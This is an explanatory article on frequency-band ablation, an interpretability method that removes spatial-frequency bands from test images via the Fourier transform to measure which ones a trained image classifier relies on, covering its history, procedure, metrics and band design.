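# Frequency-band ablation: finding which image features a trained classifier relies on by removing spatial frequencies

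## Spatial frequencies in images and why one would remove them

Frequency-band ablation is a way to find which image features a trained classifier relies on. A spatial frequency is the number of times a brightness pattern repeats across an image. A distant brick wall has a high spatial frequency, while a sky that slowly darkens towards the horizon has a low one. The method removes one range of spatial frequencies from each test image, runs the classifier again and counts how many predictions change. If many change, the classifier probably uses information in that range.

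A trained image classifier is a fixed function $f$ that takes the pixel values of an image $x$ and returns one score for each class, such as "cat", "truck" or "ship". The class with the highest score is the prediction. Training sets the function's parameters, often many millions of them. Anyone with access to the parameters can compute the scores, but nobody can tell from reading them whether the classifier labels an image "cat" because of the cat's outline, its fur, the sofa under it or some trace of the camera.

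High accuracy doesn't show which features a classifier relies on, because several properties of an image can correlate with the label in both the training and test data. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes et al., 2019) cites an artificial dataset of handwritten digits in which the position of a single pixel reveals the label. A classifier that relies on that pixel does well until someone removes it. Frequency-band ablation also tests how predictions change when something is removed from the image, but it removes a range of spatial frequencies.

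### The Fourier transform of an image

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Each wave is a pattern of light and dark stripes covering the whole picture, described by how fine the stripes are, which way they run, how strong their contrast is, and where they fall. Fineness and direction follow from two whole numbers, the cycles the wave completes from left to right and from top to bottom. One of Brayer's worked examples is a wave with 4 cycles across and 16 down, which has an overall frequency of $\sqrt{4^2+16^2}$, or about 16.5 cycles per image.

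For an image $x$ that is $M$ pixels wide and $N$ pixels high, the two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform is

$$X[p,q]=\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x[m,n]\,e^{-2\pi i\,(pm/M+qn/N)}.$$

The formula multiplies the image, pixel by pixel, by a wave with $p$ cycles across and $q$ cycles down, and adds up the products. The sum is large when the image's brightness rises and falls in step with the wave. Each result $X[p,q]$, called a Fourier coefficient, is a complex number. Its magnitude, $\sqrt{\mathrm{Re}^2+\mathrm{Im}^2}$, is the wave's amplitude, or strength, and its angle is the wave's phase, or position within the image.

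The inverse transform adds the waves up again:

$$x[m,n]=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{p=0}^{M-1}\sum_{q=0}^{N-1}X[p,q]\,e^{2\pi i\,(pm/M+qn/N)}.$$

Applying the transform and then its inverse recovers the original image exactly. Conventions differ on where to put the scaling factor, but this makes no substantive difference. A colour image has a separate transform for each colour channel.

At $p=q=0$ the wave is flat, so $X[0,0]$ is the sum of all pixel values, and dividing it by the number of pixels gives the mean brightness of the channel. This coefficient is the zero-frequency, or DC, term. Pictures of the spectrum usually place it in the centre, so frequency increases with distance from the centre and a band, meaning a range of frequencies, is a ring. For an ordinary image, whose pixel values are real numbers, every wave appears as two points on opposite sides of the centre and equally far from it,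 so a ring that contains one also contains the other.

The highest spatial frequency an image can contain along each axis is half a cycle per pixel, because the finest possible stripes alternate between one pixel and the next. The limit is therefore 16 cycles per image for an image 32 pixels wide, and 112 for one 224 pixels wide. Dividing cycles per image by the width in pixels gives cycles per pixel.

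Band removal is possible because the transform is linear. If we split the coefficients into two groups and invert each group with the other set to zero, the two resulting images add up exactly to the original. Deleting a band therefore means subtracting the image made of that band's waves alone.

Phase often matters more than amplitude for recognising a picture. Nayar (2022), in *Image Processing II*, a Columbia University lecture text, shows this with a photograph of Marilyn Monroe. The picture is unrecognisable when its amplitudes are kept and all its phases are set to zero, but Monroe is plainly visible when the phases are kept and the amplitudes are replaced with averages from other natural images.

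### What the frequencies look like in a photograph

Keeping only the lowest frequencies of a photograph leaves a blurred image that shows the layout of the scene, the large patches of colour and the shading. Middle frequencies add the parts of objects and their main contours. The highest frequencies carry fine texture such as fur or fabric, the sharpness of edges, and much of the visible grain. *Spatial-Frequency Aware for Object Detection in RAW Image* (2025) similarly describes its low-frequency maps as blurred and holding overall structure and illumination, and its high-frequency maps as bringing out edges, noise and fine textures.

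Nayar's lecture shows a hybrid image that combines the low frequencies of a photo of Marilyn Monroe with the high frequencies of a photo of Albert Einstein. Up close, a viewer sees mostly Einstein. From across the room, the fine detail is too small for the eye to resolve, and the viewer sees Monroe.

Frequencies correspond only roughly to visual features. A sharp edge is a sum of many waves, coarse and fine, that all change brightness along the same line, so removing the high frequencies softens the edge without deleting it. Random pixel noise has about the same strength at every frequency, and seems to be high-frequency mainly because the photograph is so weak there. Distance also matters. The fur of a cat that fills the frame lies at lower frequencies, in cycles per image, than the fur of the same cat at the far end of a garden. *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural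 Networks*, by Abello, Hirata and Wang, divides the spectrum of very small photographs into five bands. The first few bands mix colour and edges, and removing either of the last two is barely noticeable.

That last observation has a simple cause. In natural photographs the power of a wave (its squared amplitude) falls off steeply with its frequency. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, give the rule as

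$$P(w)\propto \frac{A}{|w|^{2-\eta}},$$

where $w$ is the frequency and $A$ and $\eta$ depend on the type of image, with $\eta$ usually small. Doubling the frequency cuts the power to roughly a quarter. A large share of the coefficients can therefore go without much visible harm, which makes it an open question whether a classifier would miss them.

### What a heat map leaves out

The more common tools for explaining a prediction locate the parts of the image that influenced it. A saliency map, for example, scores each pixel or region by how much it matters to the prediction. To compute one, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) approximates the class score near the given image as a weighted sum of the pixels, and derives each pixel's importance from its weight.

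Patch occlusion covers one region of an image at a time and records the change in the output. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used this method, moving a grey square across each image to find which parts matter for its classification.

Both work well when the evidence is in one place, like a beak or a wheel, but a texture that covers the whole image is harder. Covering one patch hardly changes the score, because every other patch still carries the same texture. The map is therefore faint everywhere, although the texture as a whole may determine the class. Similarly, on a smaller scale, *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding* (2021) reports that blanking one pixel of a telescope image has a negligible effect on the network's score, so an interpretable map needs larger masks. For a texture that runs from edge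 to edge, only a mask over the whole image would be large enough. A gradient map can spread its scores over all those pixels, but the reader cannot tell from a high score whether the pixel matters for its colour, for an edge that passes through it or for the grain.

*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) describes a classifier that identifies which generator made a synthetic image. The classifier stayed accurate without the low frequencies, which hold most of the visible content, but its accuracy collapsed without the high ones. The paper then tested adding a generated image's frequencies above 0.25 cycles per pixel to other images, including real photographs and a flat grey field. The added signal kept part of its effect on the classifier even after being cut into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and shuffled. Such evidence has hardly any specific location, so a heat map can't show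 it well. Removing a frequency band removes the evidence from the whole image at once, but gives no information about where it was.

### From hearing tests to image classifiers

The reasoning behind frequency-band ablation comes from the study of hearing. In the 1930s the American physicist Harvey Fletcher introduced the critical band, the range of audio frequencies within which a second sound interferes with the hearing of a first. Noise inside this band masks a tone much more than noise well outside it. An experimenter can therefore map the band a listener uses by varying the frequency of the noise and testing whether the listener still hears the tone.

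Vision researchers adopted the procedure, using stripes instead of tones. Joshua Solomon and Denis Pelli added noise limited to a range of frequencies to pictures of letters and measured how well people could still read them. They found that readers depend on a single band about one octave (a doubling of frequency) wide, and Najib Majaj and others later found the same. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) review this work and extend it to neural networks, finding that the networks' band is at least twice as wide as the human one.

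Researchers who study letter vision also remove frequencies entirely, and *Effect of luminance noise on the object frequencies mediating letter identification* gives a rule for interpreting the results of both variants. If performance stays the same without a range of frequencies, that range is not necessary for the task; if performance suffers, the range is useful. A reader may still use a band that is not necessary, since they could manage without it when another band carries the same information. The band people use also depends on letter size. They use the finer detail of the edges for large letters and the coarser frequencies for small ones.

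A second precedent for frequency-band ablation comes from statistics. Permutation importance tests how much a model relies on one column of a table, such as age or income, by shuffling that column's values among the rows and recording how much accuracy the model loses, without changing the model itself. Abello and colleagues compare their own test, which removes frequencies and records the loss of accuracy, to Mean Decrease Accuracy, the form of permutation importance common with tree-based models. In this comparison, a band of frequencies corresponds to a column.

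Jo and Bengio used Fourier filtering to study what convolutional neural networks learn from images. These networks, which pass small filters over the image layer after layer, were then the standard design for vision. They classified new photographs very well, yet changes too small for a person to notice could make them fail. Jo and Bengio suspected that the networks were learning surface statistics of the photographs rather than the objects in them. To test this, they applied two Fourier masks that changed the statistics of the images but kept the objects the same. One mask kept all frequencies within a certain radius of the centre of the spectrum and deleted the rest. The other deleted each coefficient with a probability of 10%, using the same random pattern for every image.

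They chose the masks so that people could still recognise the objects. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, they used a radius of 11, which keeps a little over a third of the coefficients. They then trained the same 200-layer architecture separately on each version of the data and tested each trained network on all versions. The error rates were as follows.

| Training images | Tested on unfiltered | Tested on low frequencies only | Tested on random deletion |
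|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% |
| Low frequencies only | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% |
| Random deletion | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.9% |
| All three together | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.3% |

The ordinary network made more than four times as many errors once the high frequencies were removed. The low frequencies were nearly sufficient for the task, since the network trained only on them had an error rate of 7.07% on the same images, but the ordinary network had come to depend on higher frequencies as well. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, the same comparison gave error rates of 1.88% and 8.31%. Depth made little difference, as the error rate of a 92-layer ordinary network on CIFAR-10 rose from 5.54% to 25.75%.

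Jo and Bengio read the results as evidence for their suspicion, but the column for random deletion is a reason for some caution. The random mask keeps about nine tenths of the coefficients at every frequency, yet the ordinary network's errors still doubled. Part of the damage may come simply from showing the network images unlike any in its training data, and this has remained a problem for the method ever since. Training on all three versions closed most of the gap, but Jo and Bengio doubted that this taught the network anything about objects. They thought it had more likely learned a superficial tolerance for these particular filters.

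Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on heavily filtered photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. With only the lowest frequencies left, the pictures looked like blobs of colour, yet accuracy exceeded 30%. Accuracy reached 50% with only the highest frequencies, although the pictures were almost invisible until the researchers rescaled the brightness. Keeping one set of frequencies and deleting all others is called band retention. Because these networks were trained on filtered images from the start, the results show that faint high-frequency detail is informative about the label, but not whether a network trained on normal photographs relies on it. Frequency-band ablation tries to measure that reliance, meaning the dependence of a fixed classifier's output on a feature.

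Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, came closer to that. They took a network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and split each test image at a radius of 12 into a low-frequency and a high-frequency picture. For eight images shown in the paper, the network misclassifies the low-frequency picture, which looks almost identical to the original, but correctly classifies the high-frequency picture, in which almost nothing is visible.

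In their explanation, people label an image by what they can see, which the authors assume is only the low-frequency part. Training rewards a network only for matching the label, so the network may also learn to use any fine detail that happens to correlate with it. This is not necessarily overfitting in the usual sense, because the correlation can hold in the test images too.

The eight images were a selection. In a later article, *High-frequency component helps explain the generalization of convolutional neural networks*, Wang (2020) puts the number of images that behave this way at about 600 out of 60,000. Wang claims only that networks have no incentive to restrict themselves to low frequencies, not that they tend towards high ones. Other experiments in the original paper are consistent with this. Wang and colleagues split the spectrum at the same radius, trained networks on either the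 low or the high frequencies, and tested them on complete images. The networks trained on low frequencies reached 75% accuracy, while those trained on high frequencies reached 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. An ordinary network also learned the coarse patterns first. After one pass through the training data, it classified about 40% of the images correctly from frequencies within a radius of 4.

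Later work suggested that the importance of each frequency band depends more on the data. Abello and colleagues found in 2021 that the importance of high frequencies in small images did not extend to larger photographs, where lower bands tended to matter more. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022) offered a mathematical explanation in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, arguing that training makes a convolutional network most sensitive to the frequencies common in its training images. They proved results for a simplified linear network and confirmed the predictions in experiments on ordinary ones.

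More recently, *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) applied the test to models that take in both text and images, suppressing one band at a time and recording the relative drop in accuracy. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) compares how much networks trained partly on filtered images rely on each band. It suggests that such training may only weakly influence which frequencies a network relies on, because it makes the filtered-out frequencies scarcer without discouraging their use, and networks use whatever predictive cues remain.

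## The procedure: remove a band, classify again, count changed predictions

Frequency-band ablation needs a trained classifier, a set of test images and a division of the spectrum into bands. It doesn't need labels or access to the classifier's parameters, because it only compares the classifier's predictions with and without each band. The steps are:

1. Classify the original image and record the predicted class.
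2. Take the two-dimensional Fourier transform of each colour channel.
3. Multiply each transform by a mask that is 0 inside the band and 1 everywhere else.
4. Apply the inverse transform, which gives a filtered image.
5. Put the filtered image through the model's usual preprocessing and classify it.
6. Record whether the predicted class has changed.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for every other band, then start again with the next image.

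If $\mathcal F$ is the Fourier transform, $H_b$ the mask for band $b$ and $\odot$ multiplication entry by entry, the filtered image is

$$x^{(-b)}=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(H_b\odot\mathcal F(x)\big).$$

Abello and colleagues used this formula but left the zero frequency out of every band. The zero frequency holds the image's mean brightness, and removing it distorts the image so much that the classifier could fail for reasons unrelated to detail at any scale.

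Cropping and shrinking should come before the filter, because cropping changes the number of cycles per image and shrinking deletes the finest detail. Many models then subtract one fixed number from each channel and divide by another. The filter can come before or after this step, because the subtraction changes only the zero-frequency coefficient and the division scales all coefficients equally. The order does matter for models that divide each image by its own standard deviation. If a band holds a fifth of an image's variance, deleting it lowers the standard deviation by about 11%. Dividing by this smaller number makes the remaining waves about 12% stronger, so the classifier receives an image with higher contrast as well as a missing band.

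Deleting waves can also push some pixels below black or above white. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki (2026) clip such pixels to the permitted range in *Frequency-Domain Membership Inference Does Not Beat Confidence Thresholding*, where they filter images to test whether a classifier's response reveals which images it was trained on. Clipping is nonlinear, so it can put a little of the deleted band back.

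The classifier's parameters stay fixed throughout. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) likewise feeds filtered images to frozen classifiers. Retraining on filtered images would instead measure how informative the remaining frequencies are, and the two tests can give very different results. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, ran both on images such as tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces. They used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform with only real coefficients. When they deleted one frequency component at a time from the test images of a fixed network, most of the loss in accuracy came from a few of the lowest frequencies. Yet networks trained from scratch without those frequencies were up to 10% more accurate, so the original networks had relied on the low frequencies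 even though the higher ones were better predictors.

Jo and Bengio's CIFAR-10 networks showed the opposite pattern, relying on high frequencies that the task hardly required. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) reported an even larger effect. An ordinary network's accuracy fell to 27.45% without the high frequencies, but training on the filtered images lowered accuracy on the original test set by only about 3%.

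A forward pass is one run of the classifier on one image. With $n$ images and $B$ bands, the method takes $n(B+1)$ forward passes, one for each original image and one for each filtered version. A test with 1,000 images and ten bands takes 11,000 forward passes. Filtering adds little computation, and Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki report that for images of 32 by 32 pixels it takes a fraction of a forward pass.

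Computing time becomes a problem when the bands are very narrow, since an image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 25,000 distinct waves. One earlier method tests one frequency at a time, separately for each class. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, estimated that this method would take 8,500 hours, or 354 days, on a single graphics card for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

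### Why the mask must be symmetric

To delete a wave, the mask has to delete both of its coefficients, $X[p,q]$ and $X[M-p,N-q]$, where indices wrap around at the edges. A single cosine wave shows what happens otherwise:

$$\cos\theta=\tfrac12 e^{i\theta}+\tfrac12 e^{-i\theta}.$$

If the mask deletes only the second term, the inverse transform returns $\tfrac12\cos\theta+\tfrac{i}{2}\sin\theta$, which is complex and so can't be a pixel value. Programs often discard the imaginary part without warning, leaving the original wave at half its amplitude. The experimenter believes the band is gone, but the classifier can still use it, so the test may underestimate the classifier's reliance on it.

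The formula that Abello and colleagues give for a single frequency has this defect if taken literally, because its mask contains only one zero. Their experiments delete whole rings, so the problem doesn't arise. It is more likely with a mask that selects waves running in one direction, which must cover two opposite wedges of the spectrum.

A symmetric mask of zeros and ones also leaves the remaining waves where they were, because multiplying a coefficient by 1 doesn't change its phase. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki chose their filters for this property, since a filter that moved the picture would mix the effects of lost detail and movement. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, tested models that answer multiple-choice questions about images and found that shifting the picture alone changed 6.2% of one model's answers.

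### Agreement and accuracy

Let $\hat y(x)$ be the class with the highest score for image $x$. The agreement for band $b$ is the share of the $n$ images whose predicted class stays the same without the band:

$$A_b=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y(x_i)=\hat y(x_i^{(-b)})\big].$$

The bracket is 1 if the two predictions match and 0 otherwise. The drop in agreement, $1-A_b$, is the share of predictions that change, which other papers call the flip rate. Plotting $1-A_b$ for every band gives the importance profile.

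The drop in accuracy is a more common measure, and it can differ greatly from the number of changed predictions. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and removing a band has the following effect.

| Original prediction | Prediction without the band | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 650 |
| Correct | Wrong | 150 |
| Wrong | Correct | 50 |
| Wrong | A different wrong class | 60 |
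| Wrong | The same wrong class | 90 |

Without the band, 650 + 50 = 700 images are correct, so accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, a drop of 10 points. But 150 + 50 + 60 = 260 predictions changed, so agreement falls from 100% to 74%, a drop of 26 points. The drop in accuracy is smaller because the 50 corrected mistakes cancel 50 of the new ones, and the 60 images that moved from one wrong class to another don't affect accuracy. The drop in agreement can never be smaller than the change in accuracy, because a prediction can't become right or wrong without changing.

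Accuracy can stay almost the same even when many predictions change, because newly correct predictions offset newly wrong ones. In one test by Wani and colleagues, rescaling the images made 95 correct predictions wrong and 106 wrong predictions correct, out of 3,493. Accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, although 7.9% of the predictions changed. The same offsetting can happen when a frequency band is removed.

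*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), which compares language models with compressed copies of themselves, uses a count that lies between the two. It counts answers that change from correct to wrong or from wrong to correct, but not from one wrong answer to another, partly because users may care less about those changes. In the example above, this count would be 200 images, or 20%. A count meant to show what a classifier relies on should also include the other 60 images, because removing the band changed those predictions too.

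Agreement doesn't measure whether a band helps or harms the classifier's accuracy. A classifier may rely on a band that mostly causes errors, and removing that band would lower agreement while raising accuracy. Both measures are therefore worth reporting where labels are available.

Agreement does not necessarily fall to zero when a filter destroys all the useful information. If the classifier labels every filtered image "frog", its predictions still match for the images it originally labeled "frog". If it originally predicted ten classes equally often, agreement would drop by 90 percentage points instead of 100.

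### Changes that leave the predicted class the same

Removing a band can change the scores without changing the prediction. How easily the prediction changes depends on its margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. If "cat" leads "dog" by 5 and removing a band reduces the lead to 1, the prediction and the agreement stay the same. If the lead was only 0.1, almost any shift toward "dog" changes the prediction. Agreement therefore depends mostly on images that the classifier was unsure about. A classifier with large margins can also have a flatter importance profile than one with small margins, even if removing each band shifts both classifiers' scores by the same amount.

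Wani and colleagues removed increasing amounts of either the low or the high frequencies from images. In the examples they plotted, the margins shrank gradually, well before the predictions changed.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined how changes in a model's probabilities translate into changes in its decisions, meaning which token (a word or part of a word) it ranks as most likely to come next. Felicio compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models with the originals. The share of changed decisions was close to the average total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities. The median ratio between the two was 1.05. The share of changed decisions also grew roughly with the square root of Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of how much probabilities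 change, but by a factor that varied fourfold across models and texts. These experiments altered the models, not their inputs, so the ratio may be different for filtered images.

One of several ways to record changes too small to alter the prediction, such as a fall from 0.9 to 0.6, is to measure the drop in the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class. However, this measure is insensitive when the classifier is very confident. In a two-class problem, a lead of 12 in the raw scores gives a probability of 0.999994, and halving the lead lowers this only to 0.9975. Opposite changes in different images can also cancel out in the average drop, as they can in accuracy.

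Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki track the probability of the originally predicted class, not the true class. When the original prediction was wrong, the true class's probability may have little to do with why the classifier chose as it did. They keep tracking the same class even if another overtakes it, because switching to the new top class would mix a weakening of the original prediction with a change of prediction.

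Another option is the logit, the raw score before the classifier converts its scores to probabilities. In *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) defined the importance of a frequency as the drop in one class's logit after removing it. Logits don't level off near 0 and 1 as probabilities do. But if removing a band lowers all the logits by 3, the measured importance is large even though every probability is unchanged.

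The loss, which training is designed to reduce, is usually the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. It is sensitive, sometimes too sensitive, to confident mistakes. A fall in the true class's probability from 0.9 to 0.4 may well change the prediction, and it adds 0.81 to the loss. A fall from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 4.6, although the classifier was wrong both before and after. A few such images can dominate the average. Like accuracy, this loss measures performance against the label. One can also compute a loss against the classifier's original output, which needs no labels and, like agreement, measures how far the classifier's output has moved.

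Agreement isn't useful for models that output a number instead of a class, since nearly any change to the input alters the output slightly. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn for TDOA Estimation?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks that estimate the delay between a sound's arrival at two microphones. They set one frequency at a time to zero and measured how much the average error grew. This corresponds to a drop in accuracy, because the error is measured against the true delay. The counterpart of agreement would be the average difference between the estimates with and without the frequency.

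### Standard errors and paired comparisons

The 1,000 images are a sample, so another sample would give a slightly different result. For a share $p$ of $n$ independently chosen images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.26\times0.74}{1000}}\approx0.014,$$

or about 1.4 points. A 95% confidence interval for the 26-point drop runs from roughly 23 to 29 points.

Comparisons should be paired by image, using the same images in both conditions and taking the difference for each one. Pairing removes much of the variation caused by some images being easier to classify than others. In the example, the 10-point drop in accuracy has a standard error of 1.4 points when calculated from the 150 losses and 50 gains. Treating 80% and 70% as results from two unrelated samples would give a standard error of 1.9 points, and an experimenter would need almost twice as many images to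 reduce it to 1.4.

A paired comparison can show which of two bands matters more. Suppose removing the first band changes 260 of 1,000 predictions, and removing the second instead changes 230, a difference of 3 percentage points. If we treat the two counts as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is 1.9 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But 200 predictions changed in both cases, so the results differ on only 90 images, 60 whose predictions changed only without the first band and 30 only without the second. The paired standard error is 0.9 points, less than a third of the difference.

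The ten results for an image all depend on how hard that image is, so testing 1,000 images with ten bands each doesn't give 10,000 independent observations. Felicio had a similar problem with the 802 altered models, many of which shared an original model and a set of texts, and therefore treated the 54 combinations of model and text as the independent units. These standard errors also measure only the uncertainty from the choice of images. To make a claim about an architecture rather than one trained network, the experimenter has to train several copies from different random starting points, as Şirin and colleagues did with three.

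### Removal and retention

Band removal tests whether a band is necessary, given that all the others are present. Band retention tests whether it is sufficient alone. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, put both into a framework that covers 26 methods of explaining models. Let $u(S)$ be a score for the classifier's behaviour when only the set of bands $S$ is present, and let $D$ be the set of all bands. The importance of band $b$ is then

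$$\text{removal: } u(D)-u(D\setminus\{b\}),\qquad \text{retention: } u(\{b\})-u(\varnothing).$$

If the score is agreement, $u(D)$ is 1 and the removal formula gives $1-A_b$. The last term, $u(\varnothing)$, is the agreement when all bands are removed, which leaves each image as a flat field of its mean colour. This baseline can be high. When Wani and colleagues tested a model on whether certain objects were present in blank images, it output "No" nearly every time. A retained band would therefore appear to preserve most of the model's "No" answers even if it contributed nothing.

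Removing a band and keeping only that band can give opposite results. If two bands carry the same evidence, removing either one doesn't change the prediction, even though either may be enough on its own. If a classifier instead needs both coarse shape and fine texture to recognise a leopard, removing either band changes the prediction, but neither is enough on its own.

With two bands, removing one is the same as retaining the other. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* used this to test which frequencies were enough to identify the generator of a synthetic image, varying how much of the spectrum it discarded from either end. With ten bands, removing one leaves nine, while retaining one leaves only that band. The retained image usually looks much less like the training data, so the classifier may fail on it even if the band holds evidence that the classifier normally uses. A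 correct prediction from a single band is therefore more informative than an incorrect one, provided that the classifier isn't giving the same answer for every image.

In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) tested a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, trained on ten ImageNet classes. For each class, they removed one frequency at a time, ranked the frequencies by how much their removal increased the loss, and then kept only the top 5%. With the frequencies chosen for container ships, the network recognised 54% of the ships, down from 94% with the original images. But it also labelled 19% of the images from other classes as container ships, up from about 1%. Some of the correct answers may therefore come from a tendency to answer "container ship" whenever those frequencies are present.

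### One image, one class or the whole dataset

For a single image, each band gives one yes-or-no result that applies only to that image, and an image with a small margin may change class for almost any band. Measuring the margin or the logit gives a more detailed profile. Wang, Yang and colleagues plotted the drop in the logit at each frequency for one CIFAR-10 photograph and found that the low frequencies contributed little. When they averaged the same measure over all images in each class, the lowest frequency was the most important, so the photograph's profile and the class averages were poor guides to each other.

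Agreement for the whole dataset averages the yes-or-no results for all images, so it doesn't show which predictions changed. Suppose a test set contains 500 zebras and 500 ships. Removing the high band changes 50% of the predictions for zebras and 2% for ships, while removing the low band changes 2% for zebras and 50% for ships. Agreement drops by 26 points in both cases. A reader of the importance profile would conclude that the classifier relies equally on coarse and fine detail, when it relies mainly on fine detail for zebras and on coarse detail for ships.

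Real classes can differ just as much. In the experiment by Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, the network recognised 80% of zebras and 80% of Siamese cats from the top 5% of frequencies for each class, but only 2% of oxen and no wagons. The average over the ten classes is 29%, and few classes are close to it. In the later work on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio did not average over every class, because the many results close to zero would have hidden the rest. Instead, they reported the classes above and below a threshold separately.

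Experimenters can group images by their true label or, if they have no labels, by the original prediction. Grouping by true label shows which bands the classifier uses on images of zebras, for example, while grouping by prediction shows which bands it uses when it predicts "zebra", including when it is wrong.

It also helps to count how many images are sensitive to at least one band, because a low average rate of changed predictions can come from many images that are each sensitive to a different band or from a small group that is sensitive to every band. Wani and colleagues made such a count for shifts, rotations, text overlays and other changes. On average, only 7.9% of the altered images produced a different answer, but 37.6% of the original images had at least one altered version that did.

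Smaller groups give less precise results. If the 1,000 images in the earlier example belong to ten classes of 100 images each, the standard error of a 26-point drop rises from 1.4 points for the full set to 4.4 points for a single class. Ten classes and ten bands also produce 100 results to compare, and a few of them will look striking by chance.

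## Choosing the bands and making them comparable

An importance profile depends on both the classifier and where the experimenter divides the spectrum into bands. Removing a band that holds much of the image usually changes more predictions than removing one that holds little. A band can therefore score high because the classifier relies heavily on it, or only because it holds much of the image.

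### Equal widths and octaves

Field (1987) measured six photographs of natural scenes and proposed a reason why power falls roughly as $1/f^2$, where $f$ is the frequency. Stepping back from a scene moves every detail to a higher frequency. If scenes look statistically alike from any distance, this shift must leave the distribution of power unchanged, which is true only of a $1/f^2$ spectrum.

The number of waves in a thin ring grows in proportion to its radius. The total power between two frequencies is therefore

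$$E(f_1,f_2)=\int_{f_1}^{f_2}\frac{k}{f^2}\,2\pi f\,df=2\pi k\,\ln\frac{f_2}{f_1},$$

where $k$ is a constant for the image. The result depends only on the ratio of the two frequencies, so every octave holds the same power. There is as much between 2 and 4 cycles per image as between 4 and 8.

Bands of equal width divide the frequencies very differently. In an image 224 pixels wide, cuts at 28, 56 and 84 cycles split the range from 1 to 112 into four bands of almost the same width.

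| Band (cycles per image) | Share of the power | Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 28 | 70.6% | about 2,500 |
| 28 to 56 | 14.7% | about 7,400 |
| 56 to 84 | 8.6% | about 12,300 |
| 84 to 112 | 6.1% | about 17,200 |

The lowest band spans almost five octaves, while the two highest bands together span only one. The lowest band also contains nearly 12 times as much power as the highest. A classifier that relied equally on every octave would appear to rely mainly on low frequencies.

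In *Frequency Matters*, Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025) studied face recognition using bands of equal width. They removed bands four cycles wide from pairs of face photographs and measured how much a model's similarity score for each pair changed. For all the models, importance declined as frequency increased. The photographs were 112 pixels wide, so on a $1/f^2$ spectrum the band from 1 to 5 cycles would hold about 40% of the power and the band from 49 to 53 about 2%. Equal widths would therefore tend to produce such a decline anyway.

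Their main comparison is less exposed to this problem because it applies the same band to different groups of people. In most of the models, low frequencies mattered more for faces the dataset labels African than for the other groups, and high frequencies mattered more for those it labels Asian. But if the groups' photographs differ in their spectra, the same filter removes more from one group than from another.

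Octaves avoid most of the imbalance in power, since each full octave between 1 and 112 cycles holds 14.7% of the power. But they contain very different numbers of distinct waves, from only four in the octave from 1 to 2 cycles to nearly 15,000 in the octave from 56 to 112.

In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) used a finer version of the same spacing, with 12 bands whose edges grow by a constant factor of about 1.5. They wanted to predict the power in each band from a network's internal activations, and chose this spacing so that the high bands would hold enough signal to measure.

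The $1/f^2$ rule is only an average. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) tested it on 12,000 small patches of natural photographs and found an exponent close to 2. *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) gives 2.4 as a more typical exponent for natural scenes. With that exponent, the four equal-width bands would hold about 87%, 8%, 4% and 2% of the power, and each octave would hold about three quarters as much as the one below it. Field also mentions exceptions to the rule, such as a field of grass or the night sky. Measuring the average spectrum of the test images is safer than assuming one.

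Using more, narrower bands locates an effect more precisely, but removing just one may have no visible effect. Huber and Damer (2024), in *Beyond Spatial Explanations*, tried widths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 14 cycles on face photographs, and the later study used 4 as a compromise between detail and robustness. A simple check is to shift all the band edges by half a band and repeat the test. If a peak in the profile moves with the edges, it probably comes from where the bands were divided and not from the classifier.

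### The shape of a ring

There are several ways to compute a wave's distance from the centre of the spectrum using $u$, its number of cycles across the image, and $v$, its number of cycles down the image. The table compares three of them on a wave with vertical stripes and a wave with diagonal stripes that are almost equally fine.

| Distance | Formula | Shape of the ring | 11 across, 0 down | 8 across, 8 down |
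|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | $\lvert u\rvert+\lvert v\rvert$ | Diamond | 11 | 16 |
| $L_2$ (Euclidean) | $\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$ | Circle | 11 | 11.3 |
| $L_\infty$ | $\max(\lvert u\rvert,\lvert v\rvert)$ | Square | 11 | 8 |

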